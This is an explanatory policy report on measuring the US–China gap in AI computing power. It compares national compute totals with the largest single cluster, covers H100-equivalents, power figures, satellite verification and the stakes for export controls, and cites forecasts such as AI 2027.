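# Largest training cluster or total national compute: how to measure the US–China gap in AI computing power

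## What is being counted: chips, clusters and national totals

Computing power for AI, often shortened to "compute", is the capacity of specialised chips to train and run AI models. The United States has the most, followed by China. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China, and much of the argument over that policy depends on how far behind China is. Some analysts measure the gap by adding up all the AI chips each country has, while others look for the largest group of chips that one developer can use on a single model.

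The two measures can give different results even when the chips are identical. Suppose two countries each own 100,000 chips of the same type. The first country keeps them on one campus, wired together. The second spreads them across 100 data centres of 1,000 chips each, owned by different companies. Both countries can answer roughly the same number of users' questions in an hour. But a developer in the first country can train a model on all 100,000 chips at once, while a developer in the second can use only 1,000 unless it gets access to other companies' data centres and makes them work together over long distances.

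### Training a model and running it

Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, in which the computer repeatedly multiplies one large table of numbers by another (Peake, *AI Chip Architectures*). An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a chip built for that arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C. To decide which chips count, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, looked for features such as circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, support for the short number formats that AI training uses, and very fast memory.

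A count of AI computing power needs a test for which chips to include, because most of the world's chips are useless for AI. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* responds to a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that China makes 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips. That figure probably includes the chips in car engines and washing machines, which add nothing to a country's AI capacity.

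Training sets a model's weights, the many billions of numbers that make it up. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of data, and thousands of chips share this single job. In a common arrangement called data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works through different data. After each step the groups combine their corrections to the weights, and no group can begin the next step until it has the combined result, so one slow chip or cable delays all the others. ChinaTalk notes that the waiting can grow until adding chips no longer speeds up training, and that training may fail if corrections arrive late or out of step.

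Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The model makes many attempts at tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or writing code, and training adjusts its weights according to the scores. Much of the work is producing these attempts, which separate groups of chips can do independently, so the chips need to communicate less constantly than in pretraining.

Inference means running a finished model to produce outputs. A large model may not fit on one chip, so a single copy can take up several chips that have to communicate quickly. The copies don't need to communicate with each other, because each user's request is a separate job. The country with a hundred small data centres therefore loses a great deal in pretraining but little in inference, as long as each data centre can hold at least one copy of the model.

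### Site, cluster, developer, nation

A site is one data-centre campus, whoever owns or uses the chips in it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counts buildings as one data centre if they are near each other (usually less than 10 km apart) and share a hardware owner or an operator, whether or not they are networked together. A cluster is a set of accelerators connected fast enough to work together on one training job. A site may hold one cluster or several, and developers have begun to join clusters at different sites.

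The difference between a site and a cluster matters because published rankings mostly rank sites. Pilz and colleagues likewise treated everything on one contiguous campus as a single "AI supercomputer". Epoch AI did try to list clusters in an older database, but warned that some of them lack the networking for the most demanding AI work. A site's chip count is therefore an upper limit on the size of its largest cluster, which may be much smaller.

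Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest known AI site in the world. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the owner, Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, first built two clusters of about 110,000 Nvidia chips each and then added at least 220,000 more, bringing the total to about 440,000 by the summer of 2026. SpaceXAI shared these chips with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, so none of the three could assume that all 440,000 were free for its own training run. Companies seldom disclose how they divide a site, and Epoch AI acknowledges that even after a perfect analysis of the buildings, it sometimes cannot tell who uses the chips or in what proportion.

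The chips that one developer controls are another separate quantity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Google owns an enormous fleet, but Epoch AI notes that its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, shares the chips with Google's other businesses and with outside cloud customers. A developer's chips may also be spread across many sites. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using data centres with a combined electrical capacity of about 1.9 gigawatts, more than the 1.25 or so that Colossus 2, the largest single site in the world, had eleven months later.

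Even the phrase "the chips a developer uses" is ambiguous. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI cannot reassign to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that including these chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter.

A national total adds up all of a country's accelerators, so it depends on how chips are assigned to countries. If an American cloud company installs chips in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer, the chips are Malaysian by location, American by owner and Chinese by user. Such cases are common enough to affect the totals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the computing power that Chinese companies access abroad, and the largest unknown in that estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and the American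 company Oracle.

Published counts differ in whether they go by ownership, location or access. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner. The imports database described on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page counts them by location, using customs records and domestic production figures. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers only hardware physically moved into China. ChinaTalk's total adds the chips inside China to those that Chinese companies can use remotely in other countries. This is a sensible measure of the computing power available to Chinese developers, but comparing it with an American total based on ownership counts the same rented chips for both countries. Remote capacity is also less secure than hardware at home, since the cloud company can rent it to someone else or a government can cut off access.

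### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of them means little. The usual remedy is to express every chip as a fraction or multiple of one reference chip, the Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the H100-equivalent, or H100e, as follows:

H100e of a fleet = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of one H100)

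"8-bit" means that each number takes up eight binary digits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the chip can process more of them per second. Leading developers now use 8-bit formats widely for training and inference. An H100 can do at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) derives a value of about 0.76 H100e for the Ascend 910C from Huawei's disclosures. At that value, 100,000 of these chips equal 76,000 H100e. Nvidia's newer B200 is worth about 2.5 H100e, so 30,400 B200s would give the same total.

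Estimates of computing power can easily be off by a factor of two because Nvidia's data sheets usually quote a "sparse" speed, which a chip reaches only when it can skip zeros in the tables of numbers it multiplies. This is double the "dense" speed that applies to most work. ChinaTalk lists the B200 at roughly 10 quadrillion dense 8-bit operations per second, but Epoch AI's rating of 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e) implies about 5 quadrillion, so ChinaTalk probably used the sparse figure.

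Even a correct conversion relies on a chip's stated specifications. Epoch AI itself calls the unit "an imperfect proxy", and it is weaker for Chinese chips because outsiders have had little chance to test whether Huawei's hardware and software deliver the speeds Huawei states. The unit also covers only arithmetic, which is just one of the things a chip has to do.

Nvidia's H20 is the best example of this. In October 2023 the US government tightened its limits on the arithmetic speed of chips for China, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which IFP, a Washington think tank, describes as a downgraded chip designed to comply with the thresholds. Nvidia reduced the chip's arithmetic speed but kept its memory fast. By the formula above, an H20 counts as about 0.15 H100e, so 100,000 of them make 15,000 H100e. Yet ChinaTalk judges the H20 "arguably more powerful than the H100" for inference.

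The H20 has an advantage in generating text because a language model produces its answer one small piece at a time. For each piece, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory and do a few simple calculations with each weight. Fetching takes longer than calculating, so much of the H100's arithmetic speed, which is over six times the H20's, goes unused. The H20 loses its advantage in training and when a model reads a long document before answering, because both involve more calculation per fetched number. A country with a great many H20s can therefore serve far more users than its total in H100 equivalents (H100e) suggests, but its training capacity is about as small as that total implies.

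Per unit of arithmetic, the 910C has faster memory than the B200. The 100,000 Ascends in the example have a combined memory speed of 320,000 terabytes per second, compared with about 243,000 for the 30,400 B200s that match them in H100e. ChinaTalk compares single chips, 3.2 terabytes per second for the 910C and 8 for the B200, but for the 910C those figures do not support its conclusion that much of the arithmetic in a Chinese fleet would go unused in inference. The Ascends' disadvantage is that the same work needs more than three times as many chips, and data moves much more slowly between chips than inside them.

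The same ChinaTalk article illustrates that handicap with a thought experiment about two countries that have 2 million H100e each. "Nvidiana" has about 1.55 million chips, with the best concentrated in a few data centres. "Huaweiopolis" has about 7 million, mostly weak ones, and its few strong chips are scattered. ChinaTalk concludes that only Nvidiana can train the next generation of leading models. This is plausible, but the two countries differ in both chip quality and concentration, so the example cannot show how much each contributes.

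The unit is based on 8-bit speed, so it also leaves out a gain in the newest chips. The B200 can calculate with 4-bit numbers at about twice its 8-bit speed, an option that the H100 lacks. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposed an index for inference that includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Li compared the two measures in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks, had grown 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold over the same year.

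### Megawatts

The other common unit is electric power, which is useful because it can be estimated from good satellite images, while the chips inside a building can't be counted that way. Epoch AI uses the number and size of the cooling units on the roof to estimate how much heat the building can handle, and therefore how much power.

A figure in megawatts, or in gigawatts (thousands of megawatts), can refer to the power rating of the chips alone, to IT power or to total facility power. IT power includes the rest of the computing equipment, such as servers and networking. Total facility power also includes cooling and other overheads, which typically add 20 to 50% on top of IT power and bring the total to roughly twice the chips' rating. Companies do not always specify which measure they mean. Epoch AI, for example, allowed a 10% chance that OpenAI's published gigawatt figures referred to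 whole facilities.

Clusters that draw equal power can also differ in compute, because some chips do more arithmetic per watt than others. The first three rows below use the chip figures in Epoch AI's documentation. For the last row, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that 170 megawatts of IT power support about 81,000 H100e at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia.

| Chips | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e from 100 MW of IT power |
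|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 69,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 121,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 75,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C, with some older 910B (Horinger) | about 1,500 W | about 0.72 | 48,000 |

The same 100 megawatts gives two and a half times as much compute with GB200s as with Huawei's chips. Which of two sites ranks higher can depend on the unit. In Epoch AI's list, Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has more IT power than the OpenAI campus at Abilene, Texas (1,037 megawatts against 824), but fewer H100-equivalents (818,000 against 1,019,000). New Carlisle uses Amazon's own Trainium chips, while Abilene uses Nvidia's.

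Compute per watt depends on a chip's generation as well as its supplier, and it rises with each new generation. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's power capacity rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, an increase of between nine and ten times, while Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute grew about seventeenfold.

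## The case for measuring total national compute

In April 2025 Lennart Heim, who then led research on computing power at RAND, an American policy research organisation, forecast that Chinese AI models would probably match American ones before the end of the year. Alarm was already high in Washington because DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had come close to the best American models on standard tests. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argued that matching model performance was the wrong thing to worry about. The United States would still own far more AI chips than China, and the "true metric of AI leadership" might be how widely a country can put AI to work.

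Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many units, each one costs more, and it has little capacity to try other designs. A competitor with ten factories spreads its fixed costs over a much larger output and can use the savings to start new product lines. In the same way, China could produce a model as good as any American one and still benefit much less from AI than the United States.

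### What is left after the flagship

The argument starts from the point that one training run uses a small share of a country's compute. In ChinaTalk's interview *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim estimated that the leading systems of the time had around 20,000 chips. In a later essay, he estimated that Huawei alone had obtained computing power equal to about 1 million H100s, after the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made chips for it through a proxy company in breach of US rules. If the 20,000 chips were H100s, a leading training run would have needed 2% of Huawei's total.

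China can therefore carry out the same training run as the United States, but its shortage leaves less compute for everything else. Suppose that the United States has 10 million H100e and China 1 million, and that a leading model takes 100,000 H100e for several months. The United States then has 9.9 million left for other work and China has 0.9 million, a ratio of 11 to 1. If the leading run grows to 500,000 H100e, they have 9.5 million and 0.5 million left, a ratio of 19 to 1. The two countries' best models could stay level while China fell further behind in compute for other work, until the leading run needed more than China's whole supply. Heim expected something like this, writing that export controls "may eventually bite harder" as training runs grow.

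Part of the remainder goes to experiments. Developers try out many ideas on smaller models before committing to a large run, and a developer with few chips can try fewer. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put American laboratories' compute advantage at ten to a hundred times, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, blamed a shortage of compute for keeping Chinese laboratories behind, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026). Liang may have stressed the shortage because he was speaking to investors, whose money could buy more compute, but his remarks were private until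 they leaked.

The remaining compute also limits how many companies can compete at the frontier and how many customers they can serve. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, stopped taking new subscriptions when its servers neared capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

A country short of chips will usually meet its own demand before exporting any. In an interview published in Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 46*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that China could meet about a third of its own demand for compute by 2028. He describes the US–China contest as one over who can install computing power around the world.

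A lead in chips may also last longer than a lead in models. Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, explains why in a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*. Laboratories can copy one another's methods, and thieves can steal a model's weights, but neither gives a country more chips to run the model on. Over the long term, Schneider argues, what matters is "how much AI can you actually use".

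The first step of the argument does need more than a large enough total. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a republication of Heim's essay, states in a chart caption that China can still "dedicate sufficient resources" to its most important projects. This requires a Chinese developer that controls enough chips and can use them together, and a national total doesn't show whether one exists.

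### Ten times the AI workers

Heim's best-known example treats AI systems as "virtual employees" doing the kind of work that a remote colleague might do. The number of them that a country can employ depends on its compute. With about ten times China's compute, Heim argues, the United States can employ about ten times as many, in fields from drug discovery to logistics to AI research itself. The calculation behind this is:

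AI workers = total H100e × share used for inference × share of that capacity in use ÷ H100e needed per worker

If both countries use 50% of their chips for inference, keep 60% of that capacity busy and need 0.3 H100e per AI worker, the United States can run 10 million AI workers on its 10 million H100e and China 1 million on its 1 million. The 50%, 60% and 0.3 figures are invented, but they cancel out as long as they are the same for both countries, so the ratio of workers equals the ratio of compute.

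Even that ratio is uncertain in Heim's essay. The text puts US compute at "roughly 10 times" China's, but the chart gives the United States 77% and China 12%, a ratio of a little over six to one.

The example also assumes that an H100e supports the same number of workers whichever chip provides it. But generating text depends heavily on memory, as with the H20, and the gap in memory can be very different from the gap in computing power. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's 2028 output will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory packaged with AI chips) as Huawei's, and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte of that memory. This implies a gap of about 99 times in computing power. These figures cover one year's production by two companies, not national totals, but a forecast of AI workers based on computing power alone could be badly wrong.

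Another assumption is that workers in both countries need the same amount of compute. Chinese developers have worked hard to reduce that amount. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, describes models that use only some of their weights for each piece of text, and others that store their weights as 4-bit numbers. If a Chinese worker needed half as much compute as an equally good American one, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 5:1.

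But that advantage would be hard to keep. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so an American company can run the same efficient model on its own larger supply of chips. Data centres full of American chips already serve Chinese models, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026).

Finally, there has to be enough work for the additional AI workers, and for now there seems to be. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that demand for computing power has outpaced many chip manufacturers' forecasts and that chip production now limits how fast companies can expand. But ten times as many workers may not produce ten times as much value, because employers will tend to give the first ones the most valuable tasks. Heim expects the advantage to compound as AI raises productivity, and how strongly it compounds depends on how much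 value the later workers add.

### What others conclude from the total

Scott Alexander started from the same ten-to-one ratio later in 2025 but drew a different conclusion about models. His Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* treats each side's total computing power as the "simplest measure" of the race. Alexander converts the American lead into one to two years, or half to one full generation of models. By this reasoning, safety rules that added 1 or 2% to the cost of training would reduce a tenfold advantage in model size to about 9.8-fold.

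Alexander's version assumes that a country with ten times the chips can train a model ten times as large, which would be true if both countries devoted the same share of their compute to their largest run. Heim's argument depends on China being able to devote a larger share, so Heim could forecast equal models despite the unequal totals. The objection that no developer trains on a whole nation's chips is therefore stronger against Alexander's version.

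Governments also have reasons to care about the total. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), points out that a state can tax, inspect and regulate the data centres on its territory. It can also run military models without relying on a foreign provider that might cut off access in a crisis. The paper suggests that even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI infrastructure could give a country something like the power oil exporters have through OPEC, if it could credibly threaten to switch that share off.

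They also accept that hosting chips is different from owning them, so the benefits claimed for national compute depend on different counts of chips. Tax and inspection depend on the chips located in a country, rental profits on the chips it owns, and the number of AI workers on the chips it can access.

The most direct use of a national total is to set limits on chip exports. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Officials stressed that Nvidia's newer chips had already overtaken it. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, reply that enough older chips can still close the gap. They would cap the quality of exported chips at what China can make itself, and cap the quantity so that the United States keeps roughly eight or nine times China's compute. John Moolenaar,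 who chairs the House committee on competition with China, proposed a stricter rule, stopping sales whenever the American lead fell below ten to one.

Either rule would need a reliable estimate of China's total compute, and none exists. As Phillips-Robins and Tan acknowledge, the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Chips last for several years, so a mistaken approval would keep affecting the balance long after officials corrected the estimate.

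### Idle and unsuitable chips

A chip adds to the national total even if it sits unused or is poorly suited to the work people want done. This is a concern in China, where some data centres have stood idle. If the United States kept 60% of its inference capacity busy and China only 30%, a ten-to-one lead in chips would become a twenty-to-one lead in AI workers.

If Chinese chips are sitting idle, the American lead is larger than the total suggests. This supports Heim's conclusion but makes total compute a less reliable measure. The idle chips still have value, because a new owner or better software might bring them into use fairly quickly, whereas building new chip factories takes years. Moonshot's closed subscriptions show that a developer can run short of capacity in a country with chips to spare, and a national total doesn't capture that mismatch.

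Unsuitable chips are harder to count. Phillips-Robins and Tan define a country's compute as its stock of chips weighted by how effective each one is, but a chip may be effective for one job and weak at another. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that if China bought the maximum of 890,000 H200s, its total processing power would be over 250% higher than projected for 2026, and its inference capacity would rise by even more because of the H200's memory. Two totals, one based on processing power and one that includes memory, would describe this change better than a single total.

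### Capacity and adoption

Chips create little benefit if businesses and public services don't use the models that run on them. Chan, a China specialist, grants that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to build AI with general human abilities mattered. But Chan says China's policymakers care more about getting AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. The Chinese robot maker Unitree says it built over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Alexander describes China's strategy as a bet that a slightly weaker model that runs factories and drones could be worth more than a better one that answers questions in a data centre.

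Heim's side can reasonably reply that, inside China, total compute limits the adoption of models run in data centres, because each new user needs some of that capacity. A country far below the limit would gain little from more chips, but China is evidently not far below it, since its developers complain of shortages and turn away subscribers.

The limit doesn't apply when foreigners download a Chinese model and run it on their own chips, as Sebastian Mallaby, the host of Schneider's podcast interview, pointed out. China's compute is therefore a poor guide to how far its models will spread. Recent usage supports this. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, were Chinese, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

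Total national compute may be a better guide to who profits. When an American cloud company runs a Chinese model for a paying customer, the owner of the chips collects the fee. Schneider doubts that giving models away gains China much leverage, since users can replace one downloaded model with another. Chan finds that American developers earn far more directly from their models than Chinese developers do.

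Robots and cars are a more serious problem for the measure, because they do some of their computing on chips inside the machine, which a count of data-centre accelerators leaves out. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as dominant in connected devices, and the United States and its allies as dominant in digital applications, chips and cloud services. Adoption therefore doesn't favour China everywhere, and Chan notes that Waymo and Tesla are widely regarded as the leaders in self-driving technology. Heim said the economic benefits depend on the United States using its compute "strategically", and more chips alone won't get AI into American factories.

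## The case for measuring the largest concentration of compute

A national total counts a chip in a small provincial data centre the same as one in a huge cluster. Those who favour measuring the largest concentration argue that single projects produce the most capable new models, so a country's position depends on how much compute it can put behind its largest project. The strict version of this view counts only the largest single site, because the chips used in pretraining have to stay synchronized. A looser version counts all the compute that one developer can devote to one project, wherever the chips are.

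The two versions can give very different figures for the same company. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario "AI 2027", Dean (2025) estimated that OpenAI was renting the equivalent of about 460,000 H100s by the end of 2024. Only about 100,000 of them seemed to be in one cluster. Dean thought the links between OpenAI's data centres were probably not good enough for a larger training run.

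### Cluster size and training time

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, which is easy to calculate:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second of one chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation here means the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes to useful work. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, the format Dean uses. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 H100s running for 120 days do about 3.6 × 10^26 operations, close to the 3 × 10^26 that Dean estimates for OpenAI's largest run of 2024.

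A cluster of 1 million H100s could finish the same run in 12 days, or do ten times as much work in 120 days. In practice the gain would be smaller, because chips in a larger cluster spend more time waiting for one another. If utilisation fell to 25%, the larger cluster would still do about seven times as much work.

A developer with only 10,000 H100s could in principle do the same run in 1,200 days, or more than three years, but the result would be far out of date. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the compute used in leading training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, the leading runs would be over a hundred times larger by the time the small cluster finished. Developers can therefore train for longer to make up for a somewhat smaller cluster, but not for a far smaller one.

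### How fast the largest sites are growing

The record size for an AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI. This trend is based on few data points, and each is an estimate. When Epoch AI varied the estimates at random to test the trend, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

| Date | Largest site | H100e |
|---|---|---|
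| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | Amazon New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 |
| October 2027 (projected) | Google Goodnight | 2,000,000 |
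| January 2028 (projected) | Meta Hyperion | 3,700,000 |

Pilz and colleagues had found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, a slower rate over a longer period.

At a growth rate of 3.3 times a year, a site one tenth the size of the largest is about 23 months behind, meaning it would take that long to reach the largest site's present size. A site one third the size is about 11 months behind. The largest site would also have grown in the meantime.

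Electric power has grown more slowly than compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record site's power doubles every ten months, or grows about 2.3 times a year. Better chips account for most of the difference, contributing a factor of roughly 1.4 a year. A country that matched the power of American sites, but whose chips did not improve, would therefore still fall further behind in compute each year.

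Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world AI compute has also grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The largest site has therefore grown about as fast as the world total, and its share has probably changed little. At the end of March 2026 it had about 690,000 H100e out of 20.2 million, or 3.4%, so the strict measure leaves out the other 96.6%.

The record for the largest concentration of compute also moved from one site to another at least seven times between June 2025 and July 2026, always within the United States. A company's lead is therefore fragile, but the United States stayed ahead of China throughout that period.

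### Checking a site from space

One practical advantage of measuring the largest concentration of compute is that outsiders can check the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite images as a form of independent verification, useful because public information about data centres is often incomplete. Epoch AI's researchers combine satellite images with building permits and company disclosures, according to the organisation's *Methodology*.

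Epoch AI used satellite images to judge which buildings were running at Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. It concluded that the first was running in June 2025 because coloured streaks appeared on some of the rooftop fans. Satellite cameras often record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves streaks. In March 2026 a second building had its cooling towers, but there was no water vapour above them and a crane still stood over the roof, so Epoch AI did not yet count it. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Epoch AI leaves out the campus's north zone because it lacks the cooling that AI chips need.

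Images can also reveal exaggerated claims. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), Epoch AI replied that the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, too little to run the 550,000 chips it was supposed to hold, even in winter.

Epoch AI expects its compute estimates for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time. By contrast, estimates of Huawei's chip production in 2025 differed by a factor of four.

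Measuring the largest site also requires locating less of the world's compute. In late 2025 the 13 American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held about 15% of the world's AI compute, and by September 2026 a larger set of 86 sites covered 44%. Calculating a total from these sites would require guessing the rest, while ranking the largest sites requires finding only the big ones, which are hard to hide. However, Epoch AI warns that it has concentrated on the United States and may have missed a large site elsewhere, which is a problem for a comparison with China.

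### What H200 sales could build

The strict measure is directly useful in the debate over export controls. When the Trump administration approved H200 sales to China, McGuire calculated how large a data centre the chips could fill. McGuire assumed that Nvidia would sell China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027, and that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would share them equally, giving each company 750,000 in the first year. A company that put all 750,000 in one place, McGuire argues, would have a data centre three times larger than the largest one then operating, Musk's original Colossus, which had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s.

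McGuire considers this plausible because Chinese companies would probably use the chips mainly for training, which is easiest with all the chips in one place. The conclusion is that China could build "some of the largest" data centres in the world and stay competitive for years, even as larger American sites opened.

Epoch AI later estimated the record in early December 2025 at 370,000 H100e. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so each Chinese site would have been twice as large as the record, not three times. By May 2026 Meta's Prometheus had reached the same size. With the 2027 chips added, each Chinese company would have about 1.9 million H100e, slightly less than Google's projected site in October 2027 and half as much as Meta's in January 2028. All four Chinese sites would still be among the largest in the world.

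The assumption of 3 million chips matters more. IAPS estimated a maximum of 890,000 (see the previous section). If four companies split those equally, each would get about 220,000, fewer than Colossus already had when McGuire was writing. But if one company received all 890,000 and could house them together, its site would be larger than any that existed in May 2026. Both cases add the same amount to China's national total, so an export rule that caps only the total would treat them the same. A rule meant to limit the largest training runs would also have to limit how many chips any one buyer gets.

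Chips also need a building, and the largest American sites have taken just under two years to go from empty land to operation. Huawei took 20 months from clearing land at Horinger to running the first building there. Chinese companies could have installed H200s delivered in 2026 in record-sized sites that year only if they had prepared the buildings and power supply beforehand.

### Would the first developer stay ahead?

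The size of the largest cluster matters most if the first developer to reach a new capability can keep its lead. Otherwise, a country with more chips in total could catch up a few months later and then use the capability more widely.

Dean expects a lead in AI to compound, because a developer with a better model earns more revenue to spend on chips and can use the model for part of the research on its successor. Dean forecasts that AI systems will make AI research four times faster in early 2027 and ten times faster by the middle of that year. At ten times the normal speed, a rival that started three months late would be behind by two and a half years' worth of normal research, however many chips it owned.

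This idea has become important in policy. In a 2026 essay, Anthropic argues that the United States and other democracies could secure a commanding lead by 2028, but that the opportunity to lock it in may not last. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the tighter controls it recommends. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, places recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI) at the center of the American debate over technology controls.

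One good reason to doubt that a small lead would become permanent is that knowledge spreads. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind "AI 2027", itself argues in *Why America Wins* that developers constantly learn one another's methods by hiring staff, reading papers and studying finished models, which keeps all the big companies within about a year of each other. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's weights or train its own models on the outputs of American ones. A country with many chips spread across separate sites would have enough to run a stolen model.

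The other reason is that accelerated research may not need one giant cluster. Dean forecasts that in late 2027 the leading developer will use 35% of its compute for experiments, 22% to generate training data and 20% for training runs. Pretraining takes only 5% of the training-run compute, or 1% of the developer's total, down from about 24% of the total in 2024. One per cent of 15 million H100e is 150,000, which would fit in a site smaller than the largest of early 2025. The rest of the work is largely jobs that can run separately. If leads compound as Dean describes, the number of chips a developer controls would matter more than how many are in one place.

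### The "AI 2027" forecast of compute shares

Dean's forecast is the most detailed application of the looser version. It starts from a world stock of about 10 million H100e in March 2025 and projects 100 million by the end of 2027. The projected total has been fairly accurate so far. Dean expected 18 million by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later counted 20.2 million sold by then.

The forecast then divides this compute according to who uses it rather than who owns it. For companies with other large businesses, such as Google and Meta, the table below includes only the chips they use to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general human abilities.

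| User | Share of world AI compute, end of 2024 | Forecast for end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% |
| Google, AGI development | 6% | 16% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 2% | 12% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| Meta, AGI development | 4% | 6% |
| China, AGI development | 2–3% | 12% |

OpenAI here represents whichever company leads. In Dean's summary, the two or three largest developers have "a 15-20% share". This is the share of each developer, not their combined share, since OpenAI and Google together have 36% in the detailed figures.

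China's total falls only slightly, from 14% to 13%. That total includes the chips of its four largest technology companies and about half of the chips in the "rest of the world" category, many of which are in Malaysia and Singapore. But Dean assumes that China will move 90% of its compute into a single national AGI effort, up from 20% or 40% (the document gives both figures).

By pooling its compute, China could therefore devote 12% of the world's AI compute to AGI development without increasing its share of the world's chips. If it continued to use only 20% of its compute for AGI development, it would need 60% of the world's AI compute to reach the same level, which years of chip-making might not achieve. Pooling would not change China's national total, even though the largest American effort would then have less than twice the compute of the largest Chinese one.

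### How far pooling would close the gap

Many readers thought that "AI 2027" underestimated China, which trails the United States by three to six months in the scenario. The AI Futures Project replied in *Why America Wins* that "AI prowess depends on the amount of compute concentrated in a single project." It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. In both countries, the chips were divided among many companies. Google had about 15% of the world's compute and OpenAI 5 to 10%, while DeepSeek had barely 1%.

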